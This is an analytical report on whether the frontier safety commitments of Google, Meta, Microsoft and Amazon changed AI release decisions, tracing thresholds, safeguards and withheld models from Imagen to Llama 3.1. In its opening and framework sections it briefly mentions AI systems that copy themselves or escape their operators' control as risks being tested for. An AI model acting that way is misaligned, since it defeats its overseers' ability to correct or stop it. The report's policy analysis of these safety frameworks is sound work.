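# Have Big Tech Safety Commitments Changed AI Release Decisions?

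## What the companies promised and what counts as a changed release

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon build large AI models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text, code and images to write, hold conversations and carry out tasks on a computer. Since 2023, all four have published promises about how they will test their most advanced models, known in the industry as frontier models, and when they will hold one back. A safety commitment is a published promise about testing, reporting on, restricting or withholding a model. The companies are concerned with severe dangers, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, help with large cyberattacks, and AI systems that their operators can no longer control.

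The companies made these promises voluntarily and mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept them, so the wording of a promise is weak evidence of conduct. Launches are better evidence, because a company that holds back a finished model while rivals ship theirs loses money and users.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the US standards institute ANSI, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises, most of them about matters such as cybersecurity, research and the labelling of AI-made images. In the two that bear directly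 on launches, the companies promised to "red-team" major new models, which means that testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do, and to publish a report on every significant new public release. Testers were to check whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, so they did not apply to a model that only equalled GPT-4. None of the promises set a deadline for the reports. The preamble includes a duty to make products safe before public release, but no promise in the list sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could keep them all and still release a model that its own testers had found dangerous. The Associated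 Press noted on the day, in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the text also left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

The Seoul commitments address that gap. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including all four of the large ones, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government (2024) first published the text on 21 May 2024. Some press reports wrongly give the date as February, but the government's update of 7 February 2025 only added signatories.

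Paragraph I of the Seoul text commits companies to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, they set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and check whether a model has crossed one. Under paragraph IV, a company may develop and deploy a model further only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph VII commits companies to report publicly on how they do all this, except where reporting would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and to share more detail with their home governments. Like the 2023 commitments, the text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model,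 which matters for UK lawmakers' later complaint about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each signatory also promised to publish its own frontier safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A framework sets danger thresholds and states what the company will do when a model reaches one. Google did not need the commitment to act, since the version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page begins on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul text appeared. The commitment does seem to have prompted the others. Meta (2025) published its first framework on 3 February, a week before the French summit, and Microsoft and Amazon followed within days, each citing Seoul.

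Three of the four companies have since rewritten their rules. The current versions are version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory; the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026. Amazon has kept its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), of Amazon's responsible AI team, were still applying it to the model Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026.

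### How a threshold governs a launch

Companies can define a threshold by a model's capabilities or by the risk it poses. A capability threshold is a specific ability that a company can test for, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. A risk threshold is an amount of expected harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled. In practice, companies tend to combine the two. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a sequence in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) in which a company first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards,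 and then whether deploying it would be acceptable.

The process starts with a threat model, a description of how someone could use the AI model to cause a catastrophe. In one of Meta's threat models for hacking, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so far more cheaply than anyone could without advanced AI. A company uses such scenarios to work out which abilities the model would need. Google calls the minimal set a critical capability level (CCL). A model reaches Google's level for hacking if it gives enough "uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means the extra help a person gets compared with working without generative AI.

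The companies then test their models. Microsoft starts with general benchmarks for skills such as reasoning and software engineering, and looks more deeply only at models that show frontier ability. Amazon combines automated benchmarks and red-teaming with uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. A model may look harmless if testers don't draw out what it can do, so Microsoft fine-tunes models (trains them further) for the ability in question or connects them to helpful tools, and Meta typically tests a version without its safeguards.

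The company then compares the results with the threshold. Google also sets an alert threshold below a CCL to warn that a model may be near it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be just to update the alert threshold. An alert therefore does not mean that the model has been found dangerous, and it does not by itself stop a launch.

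This comparison matters because Google treats any model below all its levels as acceptable for release without further argument. It is also largely a matter of judgement. Microsoft's thresholds for autonomy refer to hours or days of human work, but its thresholds for weapons depend on whether uplift is "meaningful", and Amazon's on whether it is "material". Meta conceded in its 2025 framework that the science of testing could not yet supply definitive numbers for uplift. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists verifiability by outsiders as one quality of a good threshold. Outsiders mostly cannot verify thresholds worded like these, because two honest teams could classify the same model differently from the same scores.

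If the model has crossed a threshold, the company applies mitigations, or safeguards. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with a copy could run. Deployment mitigations limit what users can do, and include training the model to refuse, monitoring for abuse, verifying users' identity and restricting access. Most deployment mitigations fail if the company publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards and the company cannot take the model back. A dangerous finding is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold an open release than a closed one.

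The company now tests the model again and estimates the residual risk. For a model at a CCL, Google also requires a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards suffice. Its assessors may consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how often people have attempted such misuse, and how many people will have access. They may also consider whether a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release would add little risk. Because the number of users matters, the same model with the same safeguards can be acceptable for a few trusted testers but not for the public. This helps explain why companies like staged release, in which a small vetted group gets the model before the public does. Google may even skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to trusted testers if its reviewers find the residual risk acceptable.

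Someone then has to approve the launch, ask for more work or refuse.

### The current rules of the four companies

| Company | When a model reaches a threshold | If safeguards fall short | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards, a residual risk assessment and, at a CCL, a safety case | No external release until reviewers accept the residual risk | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
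| Meta | High or critical risk: validated safeguards must cut the risk to moderate or lower before deployment | No deployment; at critical risk, development continues only if catastrophic risk is acceptable | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft | High or critical risk: further review, and safeguards that bring the risk down to low or medium | Pause in development and deployment until safeguards catch up | Executive Officers for AI governance, or their delegates |
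| Amazon | Safeguards, then a second evaluation to check that they work | No deployment until further safeguards are in place | Senior leadership, in a go/no-go decision |

All four companies accept that a test result can stop a launch, but they differ on whether it can also stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists all four among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but leaves Amazon off its list of those with conditions for halting development. An Amazon model that crossed a threshold could stay in use inside the company while staff worked on safeguards, and the public might never learn of it.

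The companies also set their thresholds at different heights. A model meets Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy one. Microsoft gives a high-risk rating to a model that would meaningfully help someone with a general science education. The same model could in principle need extra safeguards at Microsoft and none at Amazon. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Models that reach them go through a lighter version of the same process. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Google published in October, assesses its model against both kinds of level.

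In every case, the person or body that decides works for the company. Amazon's evaluators report a crossed threshold to, among others, the senior vice president whose team built the model. One passage of Meta's framework lets either of two officials approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Google does not say who decides. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower tier but calls the new governance section thin and the external accountability limited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, similarly says that frameworks across the industry have "weak teeth" and that some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. The companies can also rewrite the rules. Meta labelled its high tier "Do not release" in 2025 and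 now labels it "Deploy with mitigations", though it still requires the risk to be reduced to moderate first.

### Five possible outcomes

Each launch covered by a commitment falls into one of five categories, depending on how the company's actions compare with what it would probably have done without the commitment. We judge that from evidence such as an announced release date or the company's practice with earlier models.

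- Blocked: the company gives the model or feature to nobody outside, and either abandons it or holds it back with no date in view.
- Delayed: the model comes out in the intended form but later than planned. A launch that slips for a week of extra tests belongs here if the company had otherwise been ready.
- Changed in form: the model comes out with narrower access, stronger safeguards or closed weights where the company would have published them. Staged release belongs here too, even though the general public has to wait.
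- Changed only in testing or paperwork: the company runs extra tests or publishes a model card (a document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests), but the same people get the same model at the same time.
- No visible effect: the launch goes ahead as it would have without the commitment, as far as anyone outside can tell.

A commitment to test has some value even when the model passes, because the company could not have known the result without testing. The fourth heading therefore should not be read as failure. But a pass does not show that the company would have held back a model that failed.

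### When a commitment deserves the credit

A company may release a model late or in a restricted form because of a safety commitment or for another reason. Five tests help to tell which reason applies.

A release decision counts as changed by a safety commitment only if the commitment was public beforehand. This excludes many early cases. A company that withheld a model in 2022 could not have been following a threshold set under the 2024 Seoul commitments, though it may have been following older principles of its own. A documented finding, such as a test result in a model card, must also have triggered the commitment; general unease about a technology is not enough. The company should also have named the commitment as its reason, ideally at the time, because a reason given months later may not be the real one.

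Such statements are easy to make, however. A company that gives up weeks of sales, or an open release that its developers were expecting, offers better evidence than one that describes a plan it already had as a safety measure. Staged release is harder to interpret. It can be a real sacrifice, but a company might also choose it because it is short of computing power or wants feedback from its best customers first.

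The hardest test to meet is that no rival explanation is enough to account for the decision. A company may have delayed a model because it performed badly or because a government asked. Since 2025, the law has become another rival explanation. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Microsoft attributes its 2026 revision to these rules and to a New York statute. A company that follows its own framework today may therefore be doing so because a regulator requires it. The framework may still have shaped the decision, since the law leaves much of its content to the company, but it can no longer be treated as the full explanation. When a case meets the other four tests but a rival explanation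 would also be sufficient, partial credit seems right.

### Why outsiders seldom see a blocked launch

The companies' duties to publish mostly begin with a release. Meta promises a report for each closed or open release, Amazon publishes safety information in connection with a launch, and the White House commitments to publish reports covered only public releases. A model that is never released gets no model card. If Google finds that a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities, not the public. Delays are hard to see because companies rarely announce launch dates in advance, so outsiders don't know when one has slipped. Early fixes are even harder to see. All four companies evaluate models during development, and a team that sees a worrying score can add safeguards months before release, so the launch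 looks normal.

All this makes commitments look weaker than they are, but other gaps in the record make them look stronger. A company chooses which of its acts of restraint to publicise, and it can describe a model that was too expensive or not good enough as held back out of caution. Breaches can also stay hidden. If a company publishes nothing about a test, outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped the test or kept the results private. If it tests half-heartedly, the model stays below the threshold, no rule applies, and the launch looks the same in the public record as that of a safe model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* warns that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, in order to stay below a threshold.

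## Models and features withheld under earlier AI principles, 2018 to 2024

Companies themselves announced most of the refusals to release AI models and features that outsiders can study from before the Seoul commitments. Some of these companies had AI principles, short lists of values meant to cover every AI product. Google's grew out of a dispute over Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract for software to identify and track possible drone targets. According to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, employees protested and Google dropped the project. In 2018 it promised not to use its AI in weapons.

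Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced seven principles for AI, including that it should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, and be "built and tested for safety", according to the trade news site Search Engine Land. None of the seven specifies which test result should stop a launch, so executives had to decide case by case.

### Facial and emotion recognition

In December 2018 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote that Google Cloud had chosen not to offer "general-purpose facial recognition APIs" (interfaces that let customers' software use a service) before working through important questions of technology and policy. He wanted any use of facial recognition to fit Google's principles. Bloomberg reported that researchers, activists and lawmakers were unusually united in thinking the technology could be biased and support mass surveillance. Google had no such product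 on sale, as 9to5Google pointed out, so it gave up possible future income but no existing customers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Walker did not say which questions needed answers, or whether police and military customers could still buy the technology. Outsiders therefore could not tell when Google had met its condition.

Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for one year, Vanian (2020) reported on 10 June 2020 in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*. Amazon had sold the service for nearly four years, and police used it to match faces against databases of mug shots. Amazon cited no AI principles, but in a statement reprinted in Security Sales & Integration's *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year* (2020), it called for stronger regulation and said it hoped a year would give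 Congress time to write some. Groups that rescue trafficking victims or reunite missing children with their families could go on using the software.

Outside pressure explains the timing of the halt better than any policy of Amazon's. The halt came during the protests over the death of George Floyd, two days after IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition (Access Now, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*). Research by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji had already shown racial and gender bias in Rekognition, and Courthouse News reported that civil rights groups and Amazon's own employees had pushed the company to stop selling it to government agencies. Amazon did not say why it acted when it did (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). On 18 May 2021 it extended the halt indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021). Although the halt outlasted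 the protests, it is not an example of a company keeping a safety commitment.

In June 2022 Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page document, according to Fortune (2022), that turns broad principles into requirements for product teams. The same day, it announced that it would remove features from Azure Face, a cloud service that analyses faces. These included features meant to infer people's emotions and those that guessed attributes such as gender and age. Microsoft (2022) explained that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences from faces may not hold across regions and groups of people, and that the technology raised privacy concerns. One goal in the standard requires systems to be fit for purpose, which makes it hard to justify a feature that may not measure what it is meant to measure. Existing customers kept the features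 until 30 June 2023, according to Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions*, and Microsoft kept the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for people with vision problems.

Microsoft restricted two other products without withdrawing them. Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice nearly identical to the original speaker's, and companies such as AT&T had used it for advertising characters. After an internal review of sensitive uses, Microsoft limited who could use the service, defined acceptable uses and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part. It then applied similar limits to facial recognition. Emotion recognition counts as blocked under the categories used for later launches, and the other two products count as changed in form.

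It is unclear whether the standard led to these decisions or Microsoft wrote it to fit decisions it was already making. A first version had applied inside Microsoft since 2019, but the public saw the second version only on the day of the product changes. Microsoft also says that its experience with these products informed the standard.

### Image, voice and video generators

From 2022, the companies' researchers were building systems that could produce convincing pictures, speech and video. Several times, they published a paper and samples but did not release the model.

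In May 2022, Google withheld Imagen, a model that makes photorealistic pictures from written descriptions. In Google Research's *Imagen*, the developers say they decided not to release code or a public demo because people might misuse them. They had also trained the model partly on LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web known to contain pornography and racist slurs, and their preliminary tests suggested that it favoured people with lighter skin and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes. Poor performance probably does not explain the decision, since human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of rivals, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, although Imagen did less well with images of people. DALL-E 2 had similar biases, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI was letting in testers slowly. Google could have done the same, but it said it would not release Imagen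 "without further safeguards in place". By the end of 2023, it was selling a later version, Imagen 2, to cloud customers.

Meta's Voicebox, announced on 16 June 2023, could copy the style of a voice from a two-second recording and read text in six languages. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) cites the risk of misuse as the reason for withholding the model and code "at this time". Meta had built a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech, but it would protect only people who thought to use it. According to The Stack, Meta wanted synthetic speech to be easier to detect before any release, and was working on ways to embed a hidden fingerprint in the audio. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that Microsoft had also withheld VALL-E, a voice model that Voicebox outperformed. Meta's decision was more notable because the company made a point of sharing its AI research, though it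 also held back one size of its Llama 2 language model the following month.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers presented VASA-1, a system that turns a single photograph of a person and a sound recording into a video of that person talking. Xu, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) reported in *VASA-1* that the system could produce up to 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with one graphics card, so an impersonator would not have needed a data centre. They acknowledged the risk of impersonation, and reported that the videos still contained identifiable flaws and that their own detector distinguished VASA-1's videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. Microsoft nevertheless said it had no plans to release a demo, an API or a product until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with "proper regulations" (Biometric Update, *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake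 tool, declines to release it*).

Nobody could be certain of that, so the condition, read literally, amounted to a permanent ban. About seventeen months after setting it, on 29 September 2025, Microsoft launched Copilot Portraits, animated faces that talk with users of its Copilot assistant. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* does not mention VASA-1, but Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* reported that a post on Copilot's Discord server named it as the underlying technology. Users choose from 40 portraits, all stylised so that nobody mistakes them for photographs. At launch Microsoft offered them to a limited number of adults in three countries, with time limits and clear signs that the user was talking to an AI. Users cannot supply their own photographs, so releasing the technology in this form avoids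 most of the impersonation risk that Microsoft gave as its reason for withholding VASA-1.

### What the companies gave up

None of these decisions put a main source of revenue at risk. Imagen, Voicebox and VASA-1 were research systems without customers, and Google had no facial recognition service to withdraw. Only Amazon and Microsoft withdrew anything from paying customers, and each gave up one group of customers or a few features within a much larger cloud business.

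The three decisions about faces all followed years of public criticism. With the generators, the companies announced each system and their refusal to release it at the same time, before anyone outside could campaign against it. But a company gives up little by such a refusal, and it can be good publicity, because calling a model too convincing to release tells the public how good it is. Biometric Update made a similar point about VASA-1, remarking that Microsoft had surely not announced it to apologise.

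Few of the decisions rested on a written rule. Walker invoked Google's principles in general terms, while Microsoft tied its 2022 changes to particular requirements in its standard. When the companies announced the three generators, they described dangers but cited no rule that required them to withhold the systems. Their researchers may have acted from real concern, and withholding the generators made people who might have been impersonated safer. But only the Microsoft case is strong evidence that a published commitment can stop a launch, and it concerned features that the company had reason to think did not work.

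### LaMDA, Bard and the arrival of ChatGPT

Google's chatbot is a harder test because executives came to see it as important to the company's main business. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, began it as a side project around 2018 under the name Meena. When Google described Meena in a 2020 paper, the team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. 9to5Google (2023) also reports a vaguer statement from a Google spokesman that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years".

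The team then built a larger version, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), with Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind most modern language models. Pichai showed recorded conversations with it at Google's annual conference in May 2021, and staff experimented with it in Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Executives still would not allow a public demo. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to found a chatbot company, Character. Google again considered releasing LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had caused a dispute inside the company by concluding that the model was sentient.

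Google had reasons for caution besides its principles. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared damage to the company's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. The executives had also seen Microsoft, a rival, withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into expressing support for Hitler.

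OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At a Google staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that executives defended the slower approach. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reproduced remarks by Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, who said that wrong answers posed much more "reputational risk" to Google than to a small startup.

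Google's slower approach ended within weeks. On 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Microsoft presented a version of Bing with OpenAI's technology the next day. Google released Bard to selected testers first, then to the public in the United States and Britain in March, but not in the EU until July. Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in its first demonstration video, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply (Fortune, 2023).

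Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which may be part of the explanation but is unlikely to be the main part. The technology still produced false information, including restaurants that did not exist. Google told the Journal that it often reconsidered its conditions for release and wanted testers to have Bard while excitement was high, even if it was imperfect. That suggests Google's standard for release had changed more than the model had. Google's current framework would allow it to count a rival's similar chatbot in favour of a release, but its 2018 principles had no such provision.

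In October 2023, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified in the US Justice Department's lawsuit over Google's dominance in search. He said Google had held the technology back because it was "not quite yet responsible" to put it in front of users, given concerns about "factuality and toxicity". The government's lawyers pointed instead to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). Raghavan had an interest in giving this account, because it made a company accused of monopoly look careful rather than complacent. But his account agrees with what Nemade said about 2020, and the problems were real. Microsoft had to shorten conversations with its new Bing after the chatbot gave some users disturbing replies.

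The principles therefore deserve partial credit for a delay of about three years. Google had published them before the first refusal, and a former insider says executives cited them. Fear of damaging Google's reputation and search revenue might have caused the same delay without them, and they did not stop Google from releasing the chatbot once waiting became commercially costly.

### Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge

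Google's 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights instead of the bans.

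The list of bans had been the firmest part of the 2018 text. Outsiders could in principle check whether Google had signed a weapons contract, but they can rarely check whether it has properly weighed benefits against risks. Google removed the bans less than seven years after adopting them, and it needed nobody's permission. On the same day, it published a revised Frontier Safety Framework. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, so they do not replace a ban on selling AI for weapons or surveillance.

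## Llama releases before and after Meta's risk thresholds

Of the four companies, Meta went furthest in publishing open weights. From July 2023, almost anyone who accepted its licence could download its leading language models, called Llama, and run them without Meta seeing how they were used. Meta could not take back a Llama model that turned out to be dangerous, so testing could affect a release only if it was done beforehand.

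### Llama 2 and the missing 34B model

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for research and commercial use. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter model and published its scores, but withheld the weights. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explained in a footnote to *Llama 2* that Meta was delaying that model's release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team" it.

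Meta delayed the 34B model even though training it had taken nearly a third of the computing time spent on the whole family. It is unclear how the delay improved safety. The 70B model, which Meta released on the launch date, scored higher in every category of benchmark that Touvron and colleagues reported, so anyone who wanted a capable model to misuse would have taken that one. The footnote also suggests that Meta held back one size rather than move its launch date.

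No published commitment required this. The White House commitments came three days later, and Llama 2 was too weak to fall under them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the 70B model scored 68.9 and GPT-4 scored 86.4. Meta may already have been discussing the White House text, but its own practice of red-teaming models before release is enough to explain this.

The word "delaying" implied that the model would follow. About five weeks later, in August 2023, Meta released Code Llama, a set of programming models built on Llama 2 that included a modified version of the 34B model. But Meta does not appear to have ever published the general-purpose original, and it never announced that the delay had become permanent. It may have moved on to newer models.

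### The uplift studies behind Llama 3.1

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model yet, on 23 July 2024. It had agreed to the Seoul commitments by then but had not written the thresholds they called for. Nobody outside the company could say which test result would have stopped the launch. Meta had nevertheless run two uplift studies, one on chemical and biological weapons and one on hacking.

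*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes the weapons study. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, from acquiring the agent to producing, weaponising and delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, programming tools and a store of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of escaping detection.

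Teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better. The result was the same when Meta looked separately at the 70B and 405B models, and at chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that the release had a low risk of adding to the danger of such attacks.

The study had a control group and gave the model tools that a determined attacker would also use, both of which count in its favour. But Meta did not publish the number of participants, the scores or the smallest effect the study could have detected. It reported only that a preliminary study had confirmed the sample would be large enough. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether Llama 3 gave no help or gave help that the study was too imprecise to detect. The teams also produced plans on paper within a day, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model would help someone who had been stuck on laboratory work for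 months. None of the teams consisted of highly skilled people. Meta also did not report whether the participants used a version without refusal training, as an attacker with the weights could.

Meta published more about the hacking study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with the help of Llama 3.1 405B. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase.

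A 22% gain for novices would matter if it were real, but it was not statistically significant because results varied so much from person to person. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects. Everyone did the two stages in the same order, so practice in the first hour may have made the model look more helpful than it was. Some participants may also have rushed the second hour because they had meetings. The study makes a large gain within an hour unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

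Meta also had the model attack a computer by itself. In 23 runs of a simulated ransomware attack, the 405B model found open ports and network services but never broke into the target machine. The researchers used fairly plain prompts. They warned that fine-tuning the model or building better software around it might work better, and anyone can try either because the weights are open.

Meta's case for release also rested on a comparison with rival models. Wan and colleagues had several models try to trick a simulated victim into a security mistake, and human graders rated their persuasiveness out of five. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 2.62, and OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90. The researchers inferred that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available. This overlooks OpenAI's ability to monitor its service and ban customers who use it for fraud. For Llama,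 the researchers recommended that cloud companies filter requests with Llama Guard 3, a free companion model, but a criminal who runs Llama on a private server has no reason to install it.

The launch went ahead as planned, so any commitment could only have affected testing. The White House commitments probably did, since Wan and colleagues cited them to explain why they measured how much Llama helped with finding software flaws and how much it helped less skilled attackers.

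### What the 2025 framework meant for open weights

The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 specified consequences for results like these. Meta based its thresholds on a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and on threat scenarios that could lead to each one. Each listed outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve in the same way with existing tools, and immediate or irreversible in its effects.

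The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release, and presents outcome-based thresholds as an alternative. Under Meta's rules, extensive knowledge of biology does not put a model over a threshold unless Meta also finds that the knowledge would help someone carry out an attack.

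Meta's framework sorted models into three risk tiers. A moderate-risk model did not give significant uplift towards any threat scenario, and Meta could release it. A high-risk model gave significant uplift but not enough for anyone to carry out a whole scenario, and only a core research team could use it until mitigations reduced the risk to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a scenario in a way Meta could not mitigate, and Meta would stop developing it.

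Meta defined "uniquely enabling" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Read literally, this makes a model's tier depend on what other companies have released. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, attackers could use that one, so Meta's model would not be uniquely enabling. A company that trails the leaders would rarely have a model classified as critical risk, however dangerous the technology had become.

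Other companies' releases also affect whether a model reaches the high tier. In 2025, Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. In the 2024 weapons study, the control teams had only the web. The same model could therefore show less uplift under the 2025 definition, and every capable model anyone releases makes significant uplift harder to show.

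Google's current framework includes a similar allowance for rivals' models. The reasoning is sound only if the rival's model is as hard to control as the new one. Releasing an open model adds risk if people could previously get the same ability only through a monitored service, and Meta's definitions did not distinguish between open models and monitored services.

The high tier was the main obstacle for a company that wanted to publish weights. Meta's examples of mitigations were fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening, geographic blocks and staged release, few of which would still work once the weights were public. Meta also promised to assess each model for the kind of release it planned, taking into account the tools an attacker might add. If Meta applied this strictly, a high-risk model would be unlikely to be released openly, though the company could still offer it as a closed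 service, as it later did with Muse Spark.

Meta could also lower a model's risk tier by revising its framework after testing the model. If a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. It would add any it found to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could then drop to high risk.

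Under the second provision, Meta would weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below critical risk, although it conceded that both are hard to quantify. This category includes high-risk models, but Meta stated in another passage that it would not release them. If the stricter passage takes precedence, benefits could still influence a decision about a model near the border between moderate and high risk, where senior staff approved the final assessment of uplift.

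### The dispute over the thresholds

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the thresholds for hacking as very high and the mitigations as unpromising. Meta's wording supports the first criticism. One of its outcomes requires an AI system to break into a fully patched company network that follows best practice, from start to finish without human help, and to do so quickly or for much less than criminals charge for such services. Many real networks are far less secure, so a model that let amateurs shut down badly protected hospitals could do great harm without meeting that description.

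Meta's framework covered only catastrophes and left lesser harms to the company's wider risk assessment, but the framework set no threshold at which those lesser harms would require Meta to stop. One of its three hacking outcomes, automated scams on a scale that causes widespread economic damage, also required less technical skill.

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* calls it refreshing that Meta, which had campaigned hard for open-source AI, conceded that some models may be too dangerous to release. But it objects that the framework dealt only with people misusing AI. Meta added loss of control as a third area of risk in the framework's successor.

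Meta defended openness partly on safety grounds. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* quoted a blog post in which the company called open-sourcing AI "essential". In its framework, Meta argued that publishing weights lets outside experts assess a model's abilities independently, and that their work would improve both Meta's own evaluations and the science of testing in general.

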